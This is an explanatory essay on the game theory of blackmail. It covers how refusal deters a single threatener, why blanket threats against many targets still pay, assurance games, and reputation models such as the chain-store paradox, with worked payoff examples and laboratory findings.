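# Why refusing blackmail can fail when other people give in

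## Why refusing works when there is one blackmailer and one target

Blackmail is an attempt to get something from a person by threatening to harm them. In everyday speech the word usually means a threat to reveal a secret. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use it for any threat of harm with a demand attached, such as a ransom note or a government's ultimatum. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg treated it as a game for two players. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts the result or punishes the victim.

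According to a common argument about this game, people who are known never to give in have nothing to fear, because a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening them. Governments give this reason for refusing to pay ransoms, and some decision theorists count it in favour of their theories. With one blackmailer and one target, the argument is mostly sound, but it depends on several assumptions about the blackmailer.

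### Threats, warnings and offers

A threat, in the strict sense, is an announced plan to harm someone unless they meet a demand, where carrying out the plan would leave the threatener worse off. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) took this last condition to be the distinctive feature: the threatener has no incentive to do the harm, either before or after the target decides. Schelling preferred the word "warning" when the speaker would have such an incentive. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, since you would want to call them anyway, while telling the trespasser that you will shoot is a threat.

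"Pay your mortgage or lose the house" is also a warning. The bank repossesses because the house is worth money, and it would do so even if the prospect of repossession never made any borrower pay. A homeowner who ignores the warning on the principle of never giving in to threats will therefore lose the house.

Offers can be hard to tell apart from threats. "Pay me $5 and I will give you a loaf" and "pay me $5 or I will break your window" both leave the listener with two options, and in both the speaker wants the $5. The difference is what would have happened if the speaker had said nothing. Vladimir Nesov called this the default in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a 2010 post on the discussion site Less Wrong. In his account, a blackmailer's target faces two options that are both worse than the default, while in trade the default is worse than the deal being offered.

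Nesov questioned why the default should matter, since it is already out of reach by the time you are choosing. But without a default, "abstaining from doing harm looks exactly like doing good", and every stranger who leaves your car undamaged has done you a favour. Nesov suspected that people just use "blackmail" to name their own sense that they ought not to cooperate, in which case the advice "don't respond to blackmail" does little to settle when to refuse. One reader proposed asking what the other party would do if they thought you could not respond to incentives at all. The window-breaker, for example, would leave your window alone. Another reader objected that nobody had defined a person who cannot respond to incentives.

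People also disagree about what the default is. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures of their meeting. This seems less like plain blackmail if the couple wandered into a shot of something else and the photographer is charging a fee to suppress it. Kiener's *Coercion* recounts an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some service. The proposal is an offer if the default is the usual beating, but a threat if the default is what morality requires. Nozick used the default the slave would prefer, which makes it a threat.

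These disputes matter a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for deciding whether refusing works. Whatever we call the harm, a policy of refusal can prevent it only if someone would do it in the hope of being paid.

### Alice, Bob and the break-even rate

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing threats between powerful agents, gives a simple case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's entire fortune but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob in exchange for not pressing it. There are four possible outcomes.

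| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob gives in | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

This case meets all of Armstrong's conditions for extortion. Alice does best if Bob gives in, but giving in leaves Bob worse off than the default, in which she never makes the threat. If Alice presses the button, she does worse than if she had backed down, and Bob does worse than in the default.

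Now suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and thinks Bob will give in with probability *p*. She gains $1,000 with probability *p* and loses $500 with probability 1 − *p*. The threat pays when

1000*p* > 500(1 − *p*)

which comes to *p* > 1/3. One third is the break-even rate, the share of targets who must give in for the threat to be worth making. (With a single target the share is just a probability.)

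The general version needs three quantities. Let *G* be what the blackmailer gains if the target gives in, *C* the cost of punishing a refusal, and *m* the cost of making the threat in the first place, such as time spent preparing it or damage to the blackmailer's reputation. The threat pays when *Gp* − *C*(1 − *p*) − *m* > 0, or

*p* > (*C* + *m*) / (*G* + *C*)

If Alice must spend $100 on preparations, her break-even rate rises from 33% to 40%. If she must spend $1,000, it reaches 100%, and she cannot profit even if Bob always pays. Baumann also imagines giving Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to use it whenever Alice uses hers, punishing him costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and the break-even rate rises to 5/7, about 71%.

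The formula doesn't include Bob's potential $10,000 loss, which matters to Alice only because it makes Bob more likely to pay. Bob loses $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, so on the money alone he should pay whenever he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that she will carry it out.

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing. If Bob expects her to consider this before pressing it, he can ignore her threat. Alice therefore needs a credible threat, one that Bob has reason to expect she will carry out. Ellsberg listed four ways a blackmailer can make a threat credible: binding herself irrevocably to carry it out, putting up a forfeit that she loses by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational for her, and appearing or being irrational. The first is commitment, a step that binds someone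 to act later in a way they would otherwise prefer not to.

### How a policy of refusal removes the reason to threaten

Bob can make commitments too, by adopting a policy, which is a rule, fixed or at least predictable in advance, for what to do in each situation that might come up. Suppose he adopts a policy of refusing all such demands before Alice says anything, and she learns of it. Her estimate of *p* drops to zero. If she threatens him now, she must either spend $500 to punish him or back down in public, and neither gets her any money. If she stays quiet, she keeps her $10,000. She therefore stays quiet. Bob was ready to lose everything, but his policy costs him money only if someone tests it, which nobody has a reason to do.

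Bob's refusal can deter Alice only if she learns of it before she commits to her threat. Schelling observed that a person who seems too stubborn to heed a threat, or unable to understand it, may deter others from making it, and that real stubbornness may work better than pretending because it is more convincing. But if Alice has already wired the button to go off unless $1,000 arrives by noon, it is too late to deter her, and both lose if Bob refuses. Blackmail in this way resembles Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver who visibly commits first to going straight wins, but if both commit, they crash.

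Baumann doubts that perfect foresight would settle the matter in Bob's favour. If Alice and Bob could each read the other's mind completely, Alice might decide not to blackmail Bob because she sees that he will refuse. But it is just as plausible, at first sight, that Bob would give in because he sees that Alice will punish a refusal. Some have even argued that the worse predictor has the advantage, since only the better predictor can read the other's commitments and feel obliged to adapt to them.

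So refusal protects Bob when four things are true of Alice:

1. She can predict Bob's policy, at least roughly, before she decides whether to threaten.
2. She responds to what she predicts. She has not already bound herself, and she is not going to threaten everyone regardless.
3. Punishing costs her something. If it is free, and making the threat is free too, her break-even rate is zero, and the faintest doubt about Bob's firmness makes it worth trying.
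4. She looks only at Bob. Her decision to threaten him turns on what he will do, and on nobody else.

The first of these does not have to hold perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000, threatens damage of $1,000,000, and wrongly expects a refuser to pay 9 times in 10,000. Someone who always refuses loses $900 on average to these mistakes. Someone who always pays is threatened every time and loses $1,000, so refusing is still slightly better. Paying becomes better once the error rate exceeds one in a thousand. Alice's harm is only ten times her demand, so refusing is better for Bob unless she misjudges him more than one time in ten. The same calculation applies if Alice sometimes threatens out of spite or stupidity. The larger the harm is relative to the demand, the fewer such people it takes to make refusal a bad policy.

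### Three theories of what Bob should do

Decision theorists agree that Bob would like to be the sort of person Alice doesn't blackmail, but they disagree about what he should do if she threatens him anyway, and about whether he can be that sort of person without an outside device that holds him to refusing.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. When Bob reads Alice's message, nothing he does can unsend it. If she has bound herself to punish a refusal, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000, so he pays. Alice threatens him because she can predict this. Bob can predict it too, so he would gladly spend a few hundred dollars in advance on a contract that forced him to refuse. Causal decision theory also hampers Alice if she follows it. Unless she binds herself, she will not spend $500 to punish a refusal that has already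 happened, and Baumann points out that her targets might ignore her.

Updateless decision theory is the view that you should follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned which situation you are in. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). McAllister (2011) describes it as a procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. You calculate the expected value of every possible rule for turning observations into actions, without using what you have actually observed, and then apply the best rule to your observations. Bob has two rules to compare. If Alice predicts him well, "pay when threatened" leaves him with $9,000 and "refuse when threatened" leaves him with $10,000. He therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat, and doesn't need a contract to bind him.

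Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly. Alice has a model of Bob's reasoning, so she sends the threat if she foresees that he will pay and almost certainly sends nothing if she foresees that he will refuse. Bob prefers the second outcome, so he refuses. Updateless decision theory gives the same result in this example, but functional decision theory requires Bob to imagine his own reasoning reaching a different conclusion than it does. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do that. Critics such as Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, call choices of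 this kind irrational once the agent can see which situation it is in.

In all three versions Bob is Alice's only target, so *p* is her estimate of the probability that he will pay, and he can reduce it to zero by being firm enough. If Alice makes the same threat to everyone in a town and judges it by the total result, *p* becomes the share of townspeople who pay, and Bob is only one of the people she threatens. Armstrong concludes in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that when one extorter faces a large audience, extortion is "effective and hard to resist". Alice still breaks even when one third of her targets pay, so if two in five of Bob's neighbours pay, she can profit however firmly he refuses.

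## Why one refusal changes little when many people are threatened

A firm refusal protects Bob as long as his money is all Alice can hope to collect. In *Blackmail, continued* (2014), Stuart Armstrong asked what happens when a blackmailer threatens a whole group. His example of this "communal blackmail" was plea bargaining, in which prosecutors threaten enormous sentences so that defendants will plead guilty to something smaller. For the threat to work, prosecutors occasionally have to take someone who rejected the deal to trial and win the enormous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that they will reject every such deal is therefore still at risk, because prosecutors may choose them as "the sacrificial one made an example of".

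Armstrong agreed that nobody would make such threats if everyone followed updateless decision theory and so refused. Refusers would also be safe if everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, because hurting them would not influence the others. But real groups are mixed and people can't read minds, so Armstrong concluded that even a perfect follower of updateless decision theory must sometimes give in. One reader imagined ten updateless agents among a thousand who follow causal decision theory and judged that the ten would still be vulnerable. Another added that a minority of refusers does not make an effective threat ineffective.

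### A threat against a thousand people

Suppose Alice threatens 1,000 people, each with $10,000 like Bob. She demands $1,000 from each of them, and it still costs her $500 to wipe out one person's fortune. She makes a blanket threat, which means that she threatens everyone in the group and punishes all who refuse, whatever their character. If *k* people pay, her profit is

1000*k* − 500(1000 − *k*) = 1500*k* − 500,000

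| People who pay | Alice collects | Alice spends on punishment | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 599 | $599,000 | $200,500 | $398,500 |
| 334 | $334,000 | $333,000 | $1,000 |
| 333 | $333,000 | $333,500 | −$500 |

If 600 people would pay and one of them decides to refuse instead, Alice loses a $1,000 payment and spends $500 on punishment. Her profit falls by $1,500, or less than 0.4%. The new refuser loses $10,000 instead of $1,000. It would take 267 such changes of mind to make the threat unprofitable. If fewer people switch, they take the larger loss and the threat stays profitable.

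A large group also makes it easier for Alice to cover her fixed costs. Preparations costing $1,000 would wipe out any profit from Bob alone, but spread over 1,000 people they cost $1 each and raise her break-even rate only from 33.3% to 33.4%. *Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) models a gang that decides how much to invest up front, while its potential victims are unsure what it chose. With few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. As their number grows, that equilibrium disappears, leaving only equilibria in which the gang extorts and some violence is expected.

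All this depends on Alice being able to punish people one at a time. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann asks whether Alice could extort ten people with the same values at once, using a button that takes $1,000 from each of them. If she presses it only when too few of them pay, each has a reason to refuse and hope that enough of the others pay. Each also has to worry about paying and still losing the $1,000 because others refused. Baumann thinks this might make the ten harder to extort than one person, but isn't confident. Under a blanket threat, however, other people's payments don't protect you.

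### How likely a refusal must be to tip the balance

A refusal is pivotal if by itself it makes the blackmailer drop the threat. Suppose Alice sees everyone's policy before she decides whether to threaten. If she expects a profit, she threatens all 1,000 people and punishes everyone who refuses. Otherwise, she threatens nobody. Suppose also that your policy doesn't affect anyone else's. Whether Alice punishes you for refusing then depends on how many of the other 999 people refuse.

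| Others who refuse | You lose if you refuse | You lose if you give in |
|---|---|---|
| 665 or fewer | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Exactly 666 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 667 or more | $0 | $0 |

Your refusal is pivotal only in the middle row. In the bottom row Alice makes no threat whatever you do, so we can set that case aside. Let *q* be the probability that your refusal is pivotal, given that Alice would go ahead if you were willing to pay. Giving in costs you $1,000, and refusing costs you $10,000 with probability 1 − *q*. If you count only your own money, you should refuse when

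10,000(1 − *q*) < 1,000

which means *q* must be above 90%.

The size of the demand changes this figure. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, considers demands of $10 and $9,000 on Bob. At $10, a selfish target should refuse only if *q* is above 99.9%, because paying costs so little. At $9,000, 10% is enough. But Alice also needs fewer targets to pay when the demand is larger. She needs 98% of them at $10 but just over 5% at $9,000. At the higher demand, your refusal would therefore be pivotal only if nearly everyone else refused too.

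Someone who counts everyone's losses equally gets a very different answer. If your refusal is pivotal, then without it 334 people (including you) would have paid $1,000 each, and the other 666 would have lost $10,000 each. Your refusal saves the group

334 × $1,000 + 666 × $10,000 = $6,994,000

If it isn't pivotal, it costs the group the extra $9,000 that you lose. Refusing is worthwhile when

6,994,000*q* > 9,000(1 − *q*)

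which means *q* must be above roughly 0.13%, or about 1 in 780. Counting Alice's money as well raises this only to 0.15%. People who care about strangers somewhat less than about themselves fall in between. If a stranger's dollar matters to you a tenth as much as your own, *q* must be above 1.3%, and if it matters a hundredth as much, 11%.

Most of the benefit comes from sparing the other refusers, who have the most to lose when Alice goes ahead. The assumption about timing therefore matters a lot. If Alice has already committed to punishing every refuser, *q* is zero, and one more refusal only ruins one more person. The assumption that your policy doesn't affect other people's policies is more controversial, since people who reason alike may tend to refuse together.

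### What elections suggest about the odds

Voting theorists have long studied choices that matter only when they tip a total. In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), Toby Ord gives a lower limit for the chance that one vote decides a two-candidate election. He assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. On at least one side of the winning line, the probabilities therefore never fall as you approach the line, so a result at the line is at least as likely as the average result on that side. With *n* other voters and an underdog whose chance of winning is *u*, the chance of a decisive vote is at least 2*u*/*n*, which is 1 in *n* in an even race.

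The same reasoning works for Alice's targets, except that the refusers need a two-thirds majority. Suppose you expect most people to pay, but think there is a 10% chance that at least 666 of the other 999 will refuse. That 10% is spread over 334 possible results, from nobody else paying to 333 others paying. The result with 333 others paying must have at least an average share, so *q* is at least 0.03%, about a quarter of what even a perfect altruist needs. To be sure of reaching 0.13%, you would have to think there was about a 43% chance that enough others would refuse.

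These limits are useful only if you are unsure what the others will do. If you were certain that each of the other 999 people had an independent 60% chance of paying, the probability that exactly 333 would pay would be about 1 in 10⁶⁴. Ord describes the same problem in older models of voting. If each of *n* voters is equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance of a decisive vote is about 1 in the square root of *n*, but if each has a 50.5% chance of choosing one of them, it drops to about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for an American presidential election. Yet in 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had nearly 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote. Ord attributes the tiny estimate to the false precision of assuming you know exactly where the probability distribution peaks.

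Some elections are foregone conclusions. Andrew Gelman, discussing Ord's result in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), notes that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far below 1 in 20 million. But Ord points out that in close contests, the total benefit grows in proportion to the number of voters while the chance of being decisive shrinks in the same proportion, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan conclude in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that concern for others can make it rational for a typical person to vote even in a large election.

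The cancellation applies to Alice's threat too. With a million targets, an altruist would need only a 1 in 780,000 chance of being pivotal. But refusing costs far more than voting. A pivotal refusal saves the group about $7,000 per person, and a failed one costs the refuser $9,000. If you thought every possible number of payers among the others was equally likely, your chance *q* of being pivotal would be 1 in 667, or 0.15%. That is just enough to make refusing worthwhile for a perfect altruist, but a selfish person would need a chance 600 times as high.

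### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Writers often call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. One of Armstrong's readers remembered hearing of an attempt to get all the defendants in an American court district to reject plea bargains, and guessed that it had failed because the situation was "almost literally the prisoner's dilemma". Baumann also applies the term to the problem of getting people to work on measures against extortion in general.

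In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if nobody defected. *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma* (McAdams, 2008) gives the usual example. Two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, so both confess.

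To compare this with blackmail, suppose Alice has two targets, Bob and Carol. If one of them pays her $1,000, that more than covers the $500 it costs to punish the other, so she makes the threat unless both have a policy of refusing.

| | Carol refuses | Carol gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Bob refuses | Neither loses anything | Bob loses $10,000, Carol $1,000 |
| Bob gives in | Bob loses $1,000, Carol $10,000 | Each loses $1,000 |

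Bob should give in if Carol gives in, but he should refuse if Carol refuses, because then Alice leaves them both alone. Both outcomes are stable, meaning that neither person gains by switching alone. Games like this are called assurance games, or stag hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

McAdams finds that legal writers confuse the two games surprisingly often. Judge Frank Easterbrook and several law articles tell a version of the prisoners' story in which both go free if both stay silent. With that small change, each prisoner does best to stay silent if the other does. McAdams also criticises the common description of a bank run as a prisoner's dilemma. Withdrawing money takes some trouble, so depositors would rather leave it in if the others do, and on most days they do.

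Alice could create a true dilemma by offering a reward for giving in alone. Suppose she commits to carrying out her plan if either target is willing to pay, and to giving $2,000 to anyone who gives in while the other refuses. If Carol refuses, Bob gains a net $1,000 by giving in. If Carol gives in, Bob loses $1,000 by giving in and $10,000 by refusing. So each should give in whatever the other does. They then lose $1,000 each, and Alice never has to pay the reward.

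With 1,000 targets, if everyone gives in, nobody wants to switch, because a lone refuser would lose $9,000 more than by paying. Everyone refusing is also stable, but only barely, because someone who switches to a policy of paying neither gains nor loses. Alice still won't make a threat that only one person would pay.

A small cost on either side breaks the tie. Baumann notes that giving in encourages other people to extort you. Suppose smaller blackmailers take an average of $50 from anyone known to pay. Then each person strictly prefers to refuse when the others do, which makes this an assurance game. Suppose instead that refusing costs $50, perhaps as the fee for joining a public pledge. Then you would want to join only if exactly 666 others had. If more had joined, there would be enough without you, and if fewer had, there would be too few even with you, so in both cases you would save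 $50 by staying out.

The second version resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the voter's dilemma. Voters who know exactly how many others will turn out may settle on the smallest turnout that wins. If they have little idea, their own vote is almost certain to be either futile or unnecessary, so staying home is the better choice whatever they expect of the others. Luc Bovens argues that classic stories about public goods, including Hume's, fit this voting game better than they fit either the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game. But voting is a burden whether or not the voter's side wins, while refusing Alice harms the refuser only if too few others refuse. The assurance game therefore describes her threat better, unless refusing is itself a burden.

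### Why beliefs about the others decide the outcome

In an assurance game, the best choice depends on what you expect the other player to do. Bob should refuse if he is more than 90% sure that Carol will, and give in otherwise. The threshold is the same 90% as before because, with two targets, his refusal is pivotal exactly when she refuses too. If he thinks she is equally likely to refuse or give in, refusing costs him $5,000 on average and giving in costs $1,000. Game theorists call the outcome where both give in risk-dominant, meaning that players reach it if each treats the other's choice as a coin toss.

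Refusing is easier for Bob if he can go first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a stag hunt poses little difficulty when the players move in turn. If Carol can see that Bob has irrevocably refused, and Alice has not yet acted, Carol's best choice is to refuse too. Bob can foresee this and refuse safely, if he trusts her to work that out.

When a thousand people are threatened, each needs much more assurance that the others will refuse. Suppose known payers lose an extra $50. If enough others refuse, your refusal saves you $50, and if they don't, it costs you almost $9,000. Ignoring the tiny chance that your choice is the deciding one, you should refuse only if you are more than 99.4% sure that enough others will too. A policy of paying therefore protects you at little cost in case the others give in, but if more than a third of them adopt the same policy, Alice can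 make a profit.

Small differences in how likely people are to refuse can therefore produce opposite results. If each target has an independent 60% chance of refusing, about 600 refuse and Alice almost certainly goes ahead, but at 75%, about 750 refuse and she almost certainly doesn't. A doctor in Finland who replied to Armstrong described a similar difference between countries. Patients' relatives often threatened complaints and bad press unless the doctor moved a fairly healthy grandfather straight into a nursing home. The doctor had never given in and had suffered only harmless badmouthing, but suspected that such threats often worked in the United States, where enough trials and news stories had gone badly for doctors.

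McAdams reports two studies of this problem. Barry Weingast modelled two groups of citizens whose ruler oversteps the limits of office. Each group wants to challenge the ruler if the other will, and otherwise to keep quiet. They need an agreed sign of when to act, which a written constitution can supply. Dennis Chong studied the American civil rights movement. People who joined a successful march or boycott won admiration, and those who stayed away were sometimes shamed, but a failed event brought little of either. Joining was therefore worthwhile if enough others joined, so leaders had to persuade people that others would.

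That kind of persuasion would be useless in a true prisoner's dilemma, where someone sure that everyone else would refuse would still do better by giving in. It can work against Alice's blanket threat, but only if it convinces enough people before she acts. If 400 people were already refusing and another 100 were persuaded to join them, those 100 would lose their entire fortunes and Alice would still make a profit of $250,000.

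## Why a blackmailer punishes people who will not give in

Ruining someone who refuses costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing from that person. But a blanket threat works only if people expect her to carry it out, even against someone like Bob, who has made it clear that he will never give in.

In Armstrong's account of extortion, a blackmailer punishes a target who refuses in order to influence other targets. Armstrong imagines a blackmailer with twenty targets. When one of them resists, the blackmailer publishes that person's photos or burns down that person's shop, and the other nineteen learn that the threat is real. The blackmailer may even hope that somebody will resist, because one punishment makes the other nineteen comply fully, whereas without it all twenty might have complied grudgingly and in part. The audience for a punishment is the other targets, present or later, who learn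 of it.

A payment brings Alice twice what a punishment costs her, so punishing Bob is worthwhile if it adds more than half a payer on average, however firm Bob himself is. If nineteen people are watching, each of them need only become 3 percentage points more likely to pay.

One reply in the discussion of Armstrong's argument turned this into a test for extortion. The test is whether you would benefit from threatening someone you knew would refuse, and then punishing them even though doing so harms you too. Alice would not benefit if Bob were alone, but she would if enough people were watching.

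### When an audience helps and when it hurts

Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinksmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a deal that both sides want unless they get better terms. Friends do this over a restaurant bill, and countries do it in trade talks. An audience weakens this kind of threat, because people who hear that you wreck deals will offer you fewer of them, on worse terms. Unlike them, Alice's targets can't choose to avoid her.

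Some cases fall in between. If a small supplier has only one possible buyer, "I won't buy from you" amounts to "I will ruin you". Suppose that vetting a supplier costs the buyer $1 and that no supplier can sell for less than $10. The buyer turns down an offer of $10.50, although a replacement will cost at least $11. It then makes sure everyone hears about the refusal. This costs the buyer at least 50 cents, but it teaches the other suppliers to quote lower prices.

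Who is watching depends on how many blackmailers and targets there are. The United States and the Soviet Union had no rivals of comparable power during the Cold War, so each needed only to convince the other. Armstrong thinks there is no best policy in such a contest, because so much depends on personalities and individual decisions. With one blackmailer and many targets, as in Alice's case, the audience is other people who might pay.

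A lone target who faces many blackmailers has the strongest reason to refuse. The usual example is a government dealing with one group of hostage-takers after another. The audience is now other blackmailers, and paying one encourages the rest. If paying a first demand of $1,000 would bring nine more, Bob would lose his whole $10,000 by paying them all, so he does no worse by refusing the first, even if he is certain to be punished. The blackmailer also has less reason to carry out the punishment, because there are no other targets to impress.

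When there are many blackmailers and many targets, each blackmailer wants all the targets to believe its threats, and each target wants all the blackmailers to believe it will not give in. Armstrong expects several fairly stable patterns to be possible. A blackmailer may attack or spare a target for reasons that have nothing to do with that target.

### The chain-store paradox

It is surprisingly hard to explain why a blackmailer who cares only about money would make an example of someone. The economist Reinhard Selten showed why in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published as an article in 1978. He imagined a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

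*The Dominance of Reputation in Continuous Time* (Beck, 2024) gives the chain a payoff of 5 in a town where the rival stays out, 2 where they share the market and 0 where the chain fights. Sharing in all twenty towns would earn it 40. If it fought the first three rivals and that scared off the other seventeen, it would earn 85. The chain is in Alice's position. A rival who stays out is giving in, one who opens a shop is refusing, and a price war is the punishment.

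In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market, and the last rival will open a shop. In the nineteenth town, the chain would fight only to scare the last rival, but that rival will open anyway, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so every rival opens and the chain never fights. A supposed future agent with no later audience would be in the same position as the chain in the last town.

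Selten found a "disturbing disagreement" between this conclusion and what sensible people would do, and suggested that explaining human behaviour required a theory of limited rationality. The conclusion is hard to believe. As Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, it implies that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still confidently expect it to share. By the same logic, if Alice threatened a thousand people one after another, nobody would pay.

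### How a slight doubt restores the threat

Selten's argument requires everyone to be certain that the chain would rather share than fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, instead assumed that the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share even if nobody were watching. A "weak" chain still prefers to share, but it can now gain by behaving like a strong one.

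Their model fits Alice's case if she threatens people in turn and each sees how she treated the earlier ones. Let *b* be the highest chance of punishment at which refusing is still worthwhile, which for Bob is 1/10. Let *p* be the probability people assign to Alice being cruel, meaning that she would rather punish a refuser than do nothing.

Only a cruel Alice would punish the last target, who therefore refuses if *p* is below *b*.

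The target before that has more to fear, because an ordinary Alice might now punish a refusal in order to frighten the last one. Suppose *p* is below *b*. If an ordinary Alice never punished at this point, a punishment would prove that she was cruel, and the last target would pay, so she would want to punish after all. If she always punished, it would prove nothing. The last target would refuse anyway, and she would have wasted $500. So she punishes just often enough that a punishment raises the suspicion to exactly *b*, which leaves the last target undecided. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after a punishment equals *p* divided by the total chance of punishment. That chance must therefore be *p*/*b*, and refusing is worthwhile only if *p*/*b* < *b*, which means

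*p* < *b*²

Each additional target multiplies the threshold by *b* again. With *n* targets left, including the one deciding now, the current target refuses if *p* is below *b*ⁿ and pays if *p* is above it.

| Targets left | Suspicion needed if *b* = 1/2 | Suspicion needed if *b* = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 1 in a billion |
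| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |

With *b* = 1/2 and ten rounds to play, a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 is just enough to deter the first rival, but not the second, because deterrence with nine rounds left requires a suspicion of 1 in 512. In a game of 1,000 rounds, however, a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 deters the first 991 rivals. Alice needs even less suspicion because the harm she threatens is so large compared with her demand. If she threatens 1,000 people in turn, any suspicion greater than one in a million makes the first 995 pay.

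Kreps and Wilson also work through the end of the game when *b* is 1/2 and the suspicion is 1/10. Rivals stay out until three are left, and then one of them opens a shop. A weak chain fights this rival one time in three. Since a strong chain always fights, the total chance of a fight is 40%, low enough to make entry worthwhile. If the chain fights, the suspicion rises to 1/4, and the next rival is undecided. If it shares, everyone knows that it is weak, and both remaining rivals open shops too. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation is more valuable in their model because sharing even once destroys it completely.

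Alice may punish Bob even if he is quite sure that she isn't cruel. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that the effect can survive even if every rival knows that the chain is weak, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two rivals. The first knows that the chain prefers sharing, but the chain can't tell whether the second knows this too. Fighting the first rival lowers the chain's payoff by 0.2 but has an even chance of keeping the second one out, which would raise it by 1. The chain gains 0.3 on average by fighting, so the first rival stays out. Alice's threat unravels only if her lack of cruelty is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

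### Punishing people the threat could never move

In the Kreps-Wilson game with ordinary rivals, the early ones give in, so the chain has nobody to punish. Milgrom and Roberts add rivals who would open a shop even if they were certain of a price war, perhaps because they have no better investment. The chain fights them too. After it has fought one price war, and while many towns remain, only these rivals still challenge it, so nearly all the early punishment falls on rivals the threat could not have deterred.

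The chain puts up with this because sharing with one stubborn rival would show the ordinary ones that it is weak. There is a limit to what it will bear, though. Suppose a fraction *q* of targets will refuse whatever happens and the rest pay as long as the blackmailer's reputation is intact. Let *r* be the present value of a dollar received one round later, and let *c* be the cost of a punishment divided by the payment demanded. With a long series of targets ahead, Milgrom and Roberts' condition for punishing is

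*c* < *r*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *r*(1 − *q*))

If later payments are worth almost as much as present ones, *r* is close to 1 and the condition becomes

1 − *q* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

The right-hand side is again the break-even rate, which is one third for Alice. She will therefore keep punishing people who can't be pressured into giving in as long as more than a third of her targets can be. If a dollar in the next round is worth only 90 cents to her now, that threshold rises to 37%.

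Milgrom and Roberts also model the doubt differently, with rivals who suspect that the chain might be following a fixed rule of fighting everyone. They offer several reasons why it might, including that it may have bound itself in advance, that it may be playing some larger game, or that a company run by many people may not act like a single rational person. Even a slight suspicion can limit how often the chain is challenged. If staying out is worth at least 75% as much as entering unopposed, a chain that always fights will face at most four challenges when rivals initially put the chance that it follows this rule at about 1 in 1,000, and at most nine when they put it at about 1 in a million, however many towns there are.

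### What people do in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), people played the chain-store game for money. One player acted as a monopolist and met a different entrant in each of eight rounds. Weak monopolists earned more in any single round by letting the entrant in, while strong ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists still often fought all the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had included no strong monopolists to imitate. This may be because players are already unsure what a stranger will do.

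Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's detailed predictions. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs at Princeton to test whether the number of entrants matters. Each defender faced either four or eight entrants in turn. Entrants knew that a third of the defenders were committed to fighting, meaning they earned more by fighting than by letting an entrant in. The rest received 160 for letting an entrant in and 70 for fighting. Each new entrant saw how the defender had treated earlier ones.

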